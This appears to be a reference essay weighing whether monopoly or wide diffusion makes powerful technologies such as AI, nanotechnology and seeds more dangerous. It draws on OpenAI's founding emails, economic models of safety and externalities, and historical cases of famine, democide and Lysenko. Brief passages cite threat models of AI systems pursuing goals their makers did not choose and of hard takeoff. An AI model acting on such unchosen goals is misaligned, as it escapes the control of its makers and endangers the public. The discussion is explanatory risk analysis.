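# Monopoly, competition and the risks of powerful technologies

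## The two claims and the terms they need

Economists, political thinkers and students of technology have long disagreed about whether rivalry makes powerful organisations safer or more dangerous. The monopoly claim is that companies and governments do more damage when they have no competitors. The diffusion claim is that a dangerous technology becomes more dangerous as it spreads to more people and organisations. Campaigners and scholars have made both claims about seeds, nanotechnology and, most actively now, artificial intelligence (AI).

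People who hold the monopoly claim worry about what restrains a firm or a state that would like to behave badly. They need not think that every large firm does. Customers can leave if they have another shop to go to, as can employees with another employer and, where borders and elections allow it, citizens. When people can't leave, a firm or state that mistreats them has less to lose. The ETC Group, whose campaigning began with seeds, writes in *Corporate Concentration* that concentrated corporate power is "the defining feature of today's global economy". According to the summary in CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, extends the worry to governments and mass movements and recommends spreading technology widely as a remedy.

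People who hold the diffusion claim don't have to trust monopolists either. They start from technologies with large externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who are neither buyer nor seller. If one careless or malicious user can injure thousands of strangers, then the more users there are, the more likely it is that one of them will. Many who hold this claim also worry about races, meaning competition in which arriving first brings an extra reward, so that spending time on safety risks losing it.

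### Four things that vary separately

At least four things can change independently: how many developers there are, how close the race between them is, how many people can use what they make, and whether anyone can hold the developers to account. Less monopoly therefore does not necessarily mean more diffusion, or vice versa.

Suppose two companies build the same hazardous product, and one is a year ahead. Together they serve a thousand licensed customers, and a public inspector can shut either company down. Then four more companies enter, all five years behind the leader, and win some of the thousand customers. The number of companies building the product has tripled, but the leader is still a year ahead of its nearest rival, and the customers and the inspector are the same as before.

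If the laggard of the two companies hires away the leader's best engineers, the gap between them might fall from a year to a month. The leader could then no longer spend three months on a safety test without losing its place, even though nobody has entered the market and nobody new can use the product. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early criticism of the AI company OpenAI, rests partly on the size of this gap. It argues that, however dangerous Google's laboratory DeepMind might have been on its own, a credible close competitor made it more dangerous.

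Access can also grow on its own. The two companies could drop the licence and sell to a million people through a service they run themselves, keeping the designs in-house. The number of users would grow a thousandfold, with no new developer and no change in the lead. A legislature could also abolish the inspector without changing the companies, the lead or the customers, and then nobody could stop a company that misbehaved.

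One decision often changes several of these at once. For example, releasing an open-weight model, meaning an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, immediately adds users. It also gives other companies a base to build on, which may add developers and narrow the gap, and it lets outside researchers look for faults. For this reason, a post for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, argued against treating openness and secrecy as two ends of a single scale.

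The monopoly claim is mainly about how many developers there are and whether they are accountable. The diffusion claim is mainly about how many users there are and, for those who worry that developers will rush, how close the race is. Both claims can be true of the same industry. For example, two companies that were level in the race and sold to any buyer, without being accountable to anyone, would alarm people who hold either claim.

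### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how much of a market its largest firms hold. The simplest measure is their combined share. A finer one is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which takes every firm's percentage share *s*, squares it and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a market of ten equal firms, each share is 10 per cent, each squared share is 100, and the index is 1,000. In a market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the squares are 2,500, 900 and 400, and the index is 3,800. A market with a single seller has the maximum index of 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal firms, which is ten for the first market and about 2.6 for the second.

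Squaring the shares gives big firms extra weight. In the three-firm market, the firm with half the sales contributes about two-thirds of the index. The index therefore reflects how unequal the firms are, which their combined share does not. The top three firms hold 100 per cent whether they divide the market 50, 30 and 20 or 98, 1 and 1, but the index is 3,800 in the first case and 9,606 in the second. The index also rises when firms merge. If the firms with 30 and 20 per cent join, it rises by twice the product of their shares, here 1,200, to 5,000.

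Market power differs from concentration. It is a seller's ability to keep its price above cost, or its quality below the level that competition would require, without losing its customers. A firm with 90 per cent of sales has little market power if its customers can quickly switch to another seller at no cost.

The index is also a poor guide to races. It is 5,000 when two firms each have 50 per cent of the market and 8,200 when the split is 90 and 10. Someone worried about monopoly would prefer the even split, while someone worried about haste might prefer the lopsided one, at least if sales reflect technical position. They may not, because a laboratory with nothing on sale has a market share of zero but can still have the most advanced technology.

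### Four kinds of harm

Arguments about competition and risk also run together harms that have different victims and different causes.

A seller with market power can harm its customers by overcharging them, letting quality fall or failing to improve its product. An accident injures people unintentionally, and they may never have bought the product. In deliberate misuse, the product can work exactly as its maker intended, but someone uses it to cause harm. The remaining harm is the seizure of political power, in which a company, a faction or a government uses a capability that others lack to escape control by courts and voters.

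A change that reduces one of these harms can increase another. When a monopolist doubles the price of a poisonous chemical, sales fall, which hurts farmers but also hinders poisoners. Competition from cheaper rivals makes the chemical easier for both groups to buy.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, separates misuse by small actors, chiefly with biological and cyber weapons, from misuse by large actors, which could end in totalitarian rule. He calls the first "misuse for destruction" and the second "misuse for seizing power", labels that appear in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. He also lists "autonomy risks", in which an AI system acts on goals that its makers did not choose. These count as accidents under the fourfold division, since no person intends the result.

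*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the risks differently, into autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. Competitive deployment is a cause rather than a type of harm, and the harm it produces would usually be an accident. The paper does not count support for one step towards a catastrophe as support for the whole path, and this rule is useful well beyond AI. For example, evidence that monopolists overcharge does not show that they seize power, nor does evidence that rivals cut corners on testing show that wide access arms murderers.

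### From sterile seeds to OpenAI

Around 2000, people were making both claims about biotechnology and nanotechnology, the building of materials and devices atom by atom. The Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), a campaigning group, had attacked the "Terminator" gene, a modification that would stop farmers from saving seed for the next harvest. Monsanto, the agricultural company behind the gene, announced in 1999 that it would not bring the technology to market (Provisions Library). Patents on seeds were a wider grievance, which Kloppenburg (2013) discusses alongside growing monopoly power in the seed industry.

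Pat Mooney, RAFI's executive director, extended the argument from genes to nanotechnology. In *The ETC Century*, Mooney (1999) named three decisive issues of the coming century: the erosion of nature and culture, new technologies, and corporate concentration. RAFI soon renamed itself the ETC Group after the initials of erosion, technology and concentration. Its news release for the essay, *The "ETC" Century* (2001), forecast that before 2030 nanotechnology would transform or eliminate mining and heavy manufacture and leave production to "a corporate oligopoly". Mooney also feared lone attackers, and the release warned that biological weapons were so cheap and anonymous that somebody would use them.

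Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the best-known version of the diffusion claim in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differed from earlier dangerous technologies because they would "not require large facilities or rare raw materials", only knowledge. Individuals and small groups could therefore abuse them, a prospect he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". These quotations come from passages reproduced on a University of Washington course page.

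Similar fears led the sociologist Bryan Bruns to propose nearly the opposite policy. In a 2000–01 paper in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he proposed developing the technology like open-source software, with designs that anyone may inspect and reuse. He wanted to prevent "hostile monopolies" over the basic patents, and he expected peer review to catch design faults before they hurt anyone. He conceded that openness might give dangerous information to more people sooner. But he argued that nobody could keep the technology secret for long, so the long-run danger would be much the same with or without openness, and that licences could require safety features which an unskilled attacker would struggle to remove. In his account, openness lowers the risk of accidents but may raise the risk of misuse, at least for a time. He also assumed that development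 would take decades, and noted that advanced AI would undermine that assumption.

Two readers in a Slashdot discussion, *Open Source Nanotechnology*, reached the same impasse. One thought that the only protection against a grab for power was to "make sure everyone has it". The other replied that open development suited Linux because "you cannot hurt anyone with Linux". Nobody has built the self-replicating machines that these writers had in mind, so neither claim has been tested for nanotechnology.

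It returned with AI in 2015. On 25 May of that year Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of correspondence made public by later litigation. A month later Altman described a mission "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with a foundation owning the technology and five people deciding doubtful cases. The private plan was therefore to develop the technology first and then distribute its benefits. The emails also show a fear of one particular monopolist. Musk wrote in February 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and according to the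 emails in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* he worried that its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

OpenAI opened on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprinted the press release with this wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The statement on the company's own site (OpenAI, 2015) now ends at "as possible", without "safely". The current version therefore lacks the original's safety qualification to the diffusion claim.

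Musk and Altman defended the plan in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Scott Alexander quoted six days after the launch in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good and that "many, many AIs" would restrain the occasional bad actor, whereas a single overwhelming AI in the wrong hands would meet no resistance. This argument works only if the many AIs are roughly equal in strength and their owners can control them.

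Alexander attacked both assumptions. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test. Skipping tests is faster, so Dr. Good can win only if he knows more. If he publishes what he knows, Dr. Amoral can start from the point where Dr. Good paused to test, and the most careless person in the world determines how fast everyone moves. If AI also went from feeble to overwhelming within weeks, which Alexander called a "hard takeoff", other people's AIs would have no time to intervene, and quite possibly nobody would be "using" the winning system.

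Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. The disagreement is about how fast AI will progress, how controllable it will be, and how bad an AI monopoly would be compared with extinction. Alexander gave the monopoly little weight, pointing out that rivals had overtaken Microsoft and that governments break up companies that grow too strong. That reassurance depends on the government staying stronger than the company, and it doesn't apply if the government is itself the monopolist.

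Bill Hibbard disputed the forecast in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources, and that a system gains knowledge only by dealing with the world, which takes time and is hard to hide. He also argued that governments under public pressure could find and stop a secret project. Hibbard relied on accountability, whereas Altman had relied on numbers. The philosopher Patrick Lin had questioned OpenAI's own accountability within days of its launch, asking "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015).

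Within OpenAI, the founders quickly conceded some of the argument. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded the others a critic's email that cited Alexander's post. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever was distinguishing how many people can use a technology from how many can build it.

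OpenAI later created a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, to raise the billions of dollars it said it would need for computing and staff. Musk sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit mission. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reported that a jury in Oakland found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had missed the filing deadline, and the judge dismissed his claims. By then OpenAI, which was intended as a counterweight to Google, was worth $852 billion. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) that the trial was a reminder of how far AI's future still depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures".

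## Economic theory of harm under monopoly

Economists have worked out the harm a monopolist does to its customers more precisely than anything else in this dispute. In one version of their standard example, buyers take Q units when the price is P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competing sellers undercut one another until the price reaches 20, and buyers take 80 units.

A monopolist instead picks the output that maximises its profit, (100 − Q − 20) × Q. It makes 40 units and sells them at 60 each, for a profit of 1,600. Buyers' surplus, the amount by which they value the goods above what they pay, falls from 3,200 under competition to 800 under monopoly. Of the 2,400 that buyers lose, 1,600 goes to the monopolist as profit. The other 800 is lost to everyone, because the monopolist does not make another 40 units that buyers value at more than they cost to produce.

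The monopolist can charge 60 only if nobody else can enter the market and charge 59. Even a highly concentrated market may behave competitively when its firms fear new entrants, according to the OECD's *Theory and evidence on the potential effects of mergers*, a chapter on the seed industry. The same chapter nonetheless links concentration to higher seed prices. The example also leaves out accidents, misuse and politics, so it has to be extended to cover them.

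### Safety as a quality

A monopolist chooses its product's quality as well as its price. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argued that the quality it chooses may not be best for society, because prices don't reflect how much the keener customers value quality. When a monopolist improves its product, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to its least keen customer, who would otherwise stop buying, but society gains what the improvement is worth to all the customers together.

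The 40 customers above each buy one unit, and a safety guard would add 5 to the cost of each unit. If the customer keenest to buy values the guard at 18, the least keen values it at 2, and the rest are spread evenly between them, fitting it to every unit creates benefits of 400 at a cost of 200. But to keep all 40 customers, the monopolist can add only 2 to the price. It would lose 3 on every sale, so it leaves the guard off. A monopolist can also fit a guard that costs more than it is worth on average. It does so if the least keen customer values the guard at 8 and the keenest at nothing. Monopoly therefore distorts quality but does not always lower it. A regulator who wants to correct the distortion has to know the average value of quality across all buyers, which, as Spence pointed out, is hard to obtain.

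The distortion vanishes if every buyer values safety equally. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, set out the traditional model of this case. Let *x* be the care a firm takes, c(x) the cost of making a unit with that care, and h(x) the injury a buyer can expect from it. Buyers who understand the risk subtract h(x) from what they will pay. The firm therefore bears the injury through its price, and it chooses the care that minimises

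c(x) + h(x).

This expression does not include the number of firms or the quantity sold, so a monopolist, a competitive firm and a benevolent planner would all choose the same level of safety. This holds whether or not the law requires the firm to compensate injured buyers. The monopolist still sells too few units, but monopoly does not make those units less safe.

For example, suppose a device costing 5 per unit cuts a buyer's expected injury from 12 to 3, so buyers will pay 9 more for a product that includes it. A competitive firm that leaves the device out loses its customers to a firm that includes it. A monopolist has no rivals, but it also includes the device because doing so raises its profit from 1,600 to 1,764.

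This result depends on buyers seeing the risk. Daughety and Reinganum note that if buyers can't see it and the firm owes no compensation, the firm will spend nothing on safety, and sensible buyers will expect this. Competition does little to solve the problem, because a careful firm has higher costs and can't prove that safety is the reason. The result also fails when heavier use makes each further unit more dangerous, as it may with some medicines. A monopolist that owes no compensation then chooses more safety, at any given output, than the planner would.

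It fails again when safety requires a fixed investment, such as research or a better factory, instead of an extra cost on each unit. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models firms that first invest in safety and then decide how much to produce. In this model, adding firms always lowers each firm's safety effort if the products stay equally distinct. As products become more alike, safety effort first falls and then rises. Once products are close substitutes, a safer one takes sales from rivals, and firms may spend more on safety than is best for society, which gains nothing when a sale merely moves from one firm to another. "More competition" can thus mean more firms or more similar products, and these can have opposite effects on safety. Experiments and industry statistics are needed to measure how large these effects are in practice.

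### Harm to people who never bought the product

Now suppose that the same device protects strangers instead of buyers, so nobody will pay extra for it. A competitive firm that fits it must charge 25 while its rivals charge 20, and it sells nothing. A monopolist could fit it and still earn 1,406, but it has no financial motive to give up 194 for people who can't reward it. Competitive firms lack that motive too, and they can't afford the device unless a common rule makes every firm fit it.

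A duty to compensate strangers can give firms a reason to make their products safer, but it works imperfectly because a safer product may sell better, and more sales expose more strangers. In Daughety and Reinganum's earlier model, firms put more effort into safety as more strangers are exposed only when the extra effort lowers the total compensation they owe. Firms in the model also take too little care whenever strangers are not fully compensated, even if safety affects only the cost per unit.

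James Buchanan, later a Nobel laureate, made a more awkward point for opponents of monopoly in 1969. A monopolist of a polluting product makes less of it, and so pollutes less. If each unit does a fixed harm *e* to strangers, the best output is the one at which the last buyer's valuation just covers the cost of production plus the harm:

100 − Q = 20 + e, so Q = 80 − e.

Competitive firms and the monopolist both ignore the harm, but competitive firms make 80 units while the monopolist makes 40. The following table shows the total harm to strangers and the net surplus, which is what buyers and sellers gain minus what strangers lose.

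| Harm per unit | Best output | Harm under competition | Harm under monopoly | Net surplus, competition | Net surplus, monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 800 | 400 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 40 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| 60 | 20 | 4,800 | 2,400 | −1,600 | 0 |

Competition is better when the harm is below 20 per unit, and monopoly is better above that. At 40, the monopolist produces the best possible amount because the harm equals its markup, the difference between its price of 60 and its cost of 20. The course notes *Monopoly + Negative Externalities* reach the same condition with different figures. Above 40, even the monopolist produces too much. O'Reilly's *Market Structure and Externalities*, a textbook section, gives the general rule that competitive markets always overproduce pollution, whereas other markets may produce too much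 or too little.

Breaking up the monopolist can therefore harm third parties. With a harm of 40 per unit, full competition doubles the damage from 1,600 to 3,200 and reduces the net surplus to zero. A partial break-up has the same effects to a lesser degree. Two firms that each choose their output while taking the other's as given would make about 53 units in total, and the damage would rise to about 2,130.

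But this argument assumes that the harm is unregulated. If the government taxes each unit by 40, the harm it does, competitive firms charge 60 and make 40 units, which is the best outcome. The same tax raises the monopolist's cost per unit to 60, so it makes only 20 units and charges 80, and the net surplus falls from 800 to 600. With an accurate tax, competition produces the best outcome for any level of harm, whereas an untaxed monopoly does so only by coincidence.

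The result also depends on assuming that each unit sold causes a fixed amount of harm. That assumption suits factory smoke reasonably well, but not a dangerous design that anyone can copy after the first sale, since halving sales then prevents very little harm. Nor does it suit accidents during development, which can happen before anything is sold and depend on how many laboratories are experimenting and how carefully. A high price also turns away the buyers least able or willing to pay, who are not necessarily the most likely to cause harm.

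### Does monopoly slow invention?

The analysis so far applies to a product that doesn't change. Economists have long disagreed about whether monopolists invent more or less than competitive firms, and the answer matters a good deal if the inventions are themselves hazardous.

Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that monopolists invent less. Suppose someone finds a way to make the product above for 10 per unit instead of 20. In a competitive industry, the inventor can license the method for 10 per unit on 80 units and collect 800. A monopolist that makes the same discovery raises its output to 45 units and its profit from 1,600 to 2,025, a gain of 425. The gap is wider for a radical invention. If a new product would earn 2,500 a year and make the old one worthless, an outsider would gain 2,500, while the monopolist would gain 900 because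 it would lose the 1,600 it was already earning. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Arrow's monopolist is unusually secure because nobody else can invent. Later theorists of patent races showed that a monopolist may have a stronger reason to invent first if it expects an outsider to invent otherwise. Arrow also set aside the difficulty of stopping imitators. He conceded that monopolists might find it easier to keep the value of their inventions, but this advantage would have to outweigh the replacement effect.

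The economist Joseph Schumpeter had started from that difficulty twenty years earlier. A firm will not pay for research if imitators immediately compete the profit away. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) quotes his view that the record of progress led "to the doors of the large concerns". Schumpeter also believed that large firms could better afford research. Shapiro gives this less weight because a small firm with a good idea can now raise money from venture capitalists.

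Shapiro argues that Arrow's and Schumpeter's views are largely compatible. Arrow was concerned with what a firm has before it invents, and Schumpeter with what it can keep afterwards. A firm has most reason to invent when, much as in a race, it has few sales now, could win many by doing better, and can hold off imitators once it has won them.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to fit both effects into one curve. They followed 311 British firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. It peaked at a profit margin of about 5 per cent of sales, close to the median in their data.

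Their explanation is that the effect of competition on invention depends on how far apart the firms are in technology. When two firms are level, competition lowers both firms' profits, and either can raise its own by inventing something better. When one firm has fallen behind, fiercer competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it may stop trying. If competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and more competition speeds up invention. If competition is already intense, leaders pull ahead quickly, so more industries contain a firm that has fallen behind and has less reason to catch up, and more competition slows invention.

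Innovation can change how competitive an industry is, so it is hard to tell which causes which. Aghion and colleagues dealt with this by using government policy changes, including privatisations and the European single market, and found much the same inverted U. The evidence since then is mixed. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative link among American manufacturers. Griffith, one of the original team, and Van Reenen (2021) reviewed the later tests in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*. They judged that the inverted U had held up reasonably well, although the link was positive more often than negative. The statistician Andrew Gelman reran the data with different methods and got the curve again, but he warned in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (2025) that the result depends on assuming that one curve fits every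 industry, from leather to communications. Shapiro makes the more basic objection that the theory behind the curve treats more competition as faster imitation, which is not what happens when a regulator blocks a merger.

All of this work treats invention as good. If each new generation of a product endangers third parties, the policy conclusions reverse. Arrow's account implies that a secure monopolist delays the danger, so breaking it up would bring the danger sooner. On Schumpeter's account, the prospect of a future monopoly drives research, so weaker patents would slow it. If the inverted U is right, progress is fastest under moderate competition, and someone who wanted delay could prefer either a monopoly or a crowded market with thin margins. In all three cases, the same incentives also govern inventions that make a product safer, and patent counts do not distinguish these from dangerous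 ones.

### Exit, voice and political influence

These models assume that a monopolist pursues profit energetically. Griffith and Van Reenen quote the economist John Hicks's quip that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". A firm that prefers a quiet life may neglect safety even when safety would increase its profits.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked what makes such a firm improve. People can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Competition makes exit easy, and economists had mostly assumed that this was enough. Hirschman's counterexample was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to road transport, and the government covered the railway's losses, so losing them did it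 no financial harm. A monopolist with a few rivals may therefore make less effort to improve than one with none, if the rivals attract the customers most likely to complain.

Exit also achieves little when every firm has the same fault, because each firm can replace the unhappy customers it loses with those leaving its competitors. People who aren't customers can't use exit at all. Someone living downwind of a factory has no purchase to withdraw and must rely on voice, through courts, regulators, elections or protest. For such harms, the number of sellers matters less than whether anyone has to respond to the people harmed.

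It therefore matters whether a monopolist can use its money to avoid having to listen. The monopolist in the example would pay up to 1,600 a year to keep its position, whereas a competitive firm has no such profit to protect. A monopolist also keeps the whole benefit of the laws it obtains. Suppose a favourable law is worth 1,000 to an industry and costs 300 to win. A sole seller will pay the 300, but one of ten equal firms would gain only 100, so it will wait for the others to act. Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

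Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, in *Political Power and Market Power* (2021), compared American mergers with lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 and found that firms tended to spend more on lobbying after they merged. The link with campaign contributions was weaker. However, more lobbying doesn't necessarily bring more success, and the firms that merge may be those that were about to need political help anyway.

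There is also evidence against this view. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked in 2003 why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth to business. In about three-quarters of the results they reviewed, contributions had either no statistically significant effect on how legislators voted or the opposite of the expected effect. Contributions are only one channel of influence, so lobbying may still be effective. But industries with many sellers also win favorable laws. The United States has thousands of car dealers, and their associations have won laws in most states that restrict manufacturers from selling directly to the public. Olson's problem is real, but a good trade association can solve it, and then a competitive industry may be as hard to regulate as a monopoly.

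## The historical record of governments without rivals

So far governments have appeared mainly as a check on firms, but the monopoly claim applies to them too. If that claim is right, a ruling party that permits no elections, opposition or free press should do more damage than a government that voters can remove. Famine is a good test of this, because a government that wants to prevent mass starvation usually can.

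### Famine and the free press

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Famines mostly kill poor people who have lost the means to buy food, so a government can save them by restoring their incomes, for example with jobs on public works. A democratic government with a free press is more likely to do this, because newspapers report where people are starving and voters can remove a government that doesn't help.

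Sen mainly contrasts China with India. Nearly 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958–61, during Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. The government kept its disastrous policies for three years, and no opposition party or newspaper could criticise them. Censorship also misled the rulers. In *Development as Freedom*, Sen reported that at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

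India's last famine on a comparable scale killed about 3 million people in Bengal in 1943, four years before independence. Britain was a democracy at the time, but Bengalis could not vote its government out. A government that answers to voters may therefore still neglect people who cannot vote. The argument also does not extend to chronic malnutrition, which is rarely news. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had in total.

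The most disputed exception is the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67. Registered deaths suggest that 50,000 to 175,000 more people died than usual, although the registers were poor. *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer 2007) recounts that the national government at first denied that the crisis was severe, and that the state government refused to declare a famine before an election. The threat of losing office thus delayed relief, and only the new state government declared a famine, after winning the election.

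Plümper and Neumayer explain such cases by the cost of famine relief, which people who aren't hungry pay through taxes or higher food prices. An elected government may ignore a famine if the victims are few. If it does act, it usually has to help everyone affected, whereas an autocrat can feed only the small group whose support he needs.

Plümper and Neumayer tested this theory on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic, and they had nine of the 35 famines with recorded deaths, or about a quarter, so democracies had famines nearly as often as their numbers would suggest. But the average death toll was about 43,000 in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies. After allowing for rainfall, income, population and civil war, Plümper and Neumayer still found fewer deaths in more democratic countries, where food aid also saved more lives.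 Sen need not count most of the 35 famines as substantial, because they killed fewer than 1,000 people each, but he would have to count Sudan's in 1988, when about 250,000 people died under a parliamentary government.

In *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* (2025), an essay for the World Peace Foundation, Raffael Hueberli classified 22 famines by type of government. Thirteen struck closed autocracies and eight struck autocracies that held unfree elections. Only one, in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016, struck an electoral democracy. None struck a liberal democracy, but Africa has had few of those. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal compared famines with ratings of free expression and found that most of the largest happened under heavy censorship. Where expression was freer, usually the famine was smaller, the government lacked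 the means to act, or the victims belonged to a minority with little political influence.

The evidence depends heavily on what counts as a democracy. Plümper and Neumayer class Sudan's 1988 famine as one in a democracy, but Hueberli does not. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* explains Malawi's 2002 famine and Niger's 2005 famine by saying that most African democracies are still consolidating. That may be true, but if every famine is proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, no famine can count against Sen's claim. The statistical finding that democracy reduces deaths from famine without ruling them out is weaker than his claim and easier to defend.

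### Killing by governments

The political scientist R. J. Rummel (1994), in *Death by Government*, made the broader claim that "absolute Power kills absolutely". He counted what he called democide, the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments. This includes deaths in labour camps and deliberate famines, but not deaths in battle. His central estimates for 1900 to 1987 follow.

| Type of government | Own subjects killed | Foreigners killed | Total | Average share of population killed |
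|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.2 million | 1.9 million | 2.0 million | 0.04% |
| Authoritarian | 26.1 million | 2.6 million | 28.7 million | 1.06% |
| Totalitarian | 103.2 million | 34.8 million | 138.0 million | 4.15% |

Rummel classified governments as authoritarian if they leave institutions such as churches and businesses some independence, and as totalitarian if they control those too. He thought independent groups protect people because the groups' interests differ. Where such groups exist, officials who plan a massacre struggle to get everyone they need to cooperate, and they risk exposure by journalists or colleagues who leak.

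More than 90 per cent of the people democracies killed were foreigners, mainly civilians who died in wartime bombing. Rummel argued that this supports his rule, because wartime censorship let officials act in secret. But the victims also had no vote, which would explain the pattern equally well.

Rummel's numbers are less reliable than their precision suggests. Barbara Harff (2017), who studies genocide, wrote that he almost always chose figures close to the highest guesses. *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (Dulić, 2004) found that his estimates for communist Yugoslavia relied largely on hearsay and biased authors, and were much too high. Rummel later raised his worldwide total from 169 million to 262 million, partly because he decided that the Chinese government had intended the famine of the Great Leap Forward. But his ranking would hold even if he overstated totalitarian killing fourfold, because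 the corrected figure of about 34 million would still be 17 times the democratic total.

The larger dispute is over whether unchecked power causes mass killing. Harff regards it as a condition that permits such killing, not as the root cause. Saudi Arabia is highly authoritarian, yet its executions number only in the hundreds, while Sri Lanka's elected government authorised squads that killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people in 1989–90. Harff gives more weight to civil war, political upheaval and ideologies that exclude part of the population. Even so, she found that when states collapsed and other risk factors were present, autocracies were three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit genocide or political mass murder.

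Rummel tested his thesis statistically in *Statistics of Democide* (1997), although Harff believed he never had. Rummel compared 214 governments and found a correlation of 0.50 between a government's power over society and the killing of its own subjects, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that killing. Killing of foreigners formed a separate pattern.

### Lysenko and Soviet plant science

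The career of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko shows how a government without critics can persist in a mistake. In 1929 the Soviet government put the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in charge of a new national academy of agricultural sciences. Stalin was then forcing peasants onto collective farms, which threw agriculture into crisis, and officials wanted quick results. Lysenko offered them vernalisation, chilling the seed of winter crops so that farmers could sow it in spring. He also believed that the treated plants would pass the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew was false.

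*Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that leading breeders called vernalisation promising but advised thorough tests first. The government ignored this advice and in 1931 ordered farms to adopt vernalisation at once. Geneticists said that new crop varieties would take four or five years, so Lysenko promised them in two or three. By 1935 vernalisation had proved laborious, and it sometimes did harm by reducing germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin.

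The government dismissed Vavilov as the academy's president that year. In 1937 Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders were not supporting him, and soon afterwards the authorities shot the new president and his deputies. Between 1936 and 1938 they shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members. Lysenko became president in 1938. In 1940, after a complaint from Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent, the authorities arrested Vavilov, who starved to death in prison. At least ten other leading researchers at his plant institute were shot or died in prison.

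Biologists nevertheless went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko until August 1948, when he called a meeting of the academy with Stalin's approval. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted immediately. Officials dismissed or demoted several thousand people and destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. Lysenko kept the government's support until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

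Lysenko benefited from the Soviet famines more than he caused them, although popular accounts often blame him. The famine of 1932–33, which killed about 6 million people, followed collectivisation, grain seizures and drought, and came before he had much power. After another famine killed about 2 million people in the 1940s, he promised a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when 700 or 800 was normal.

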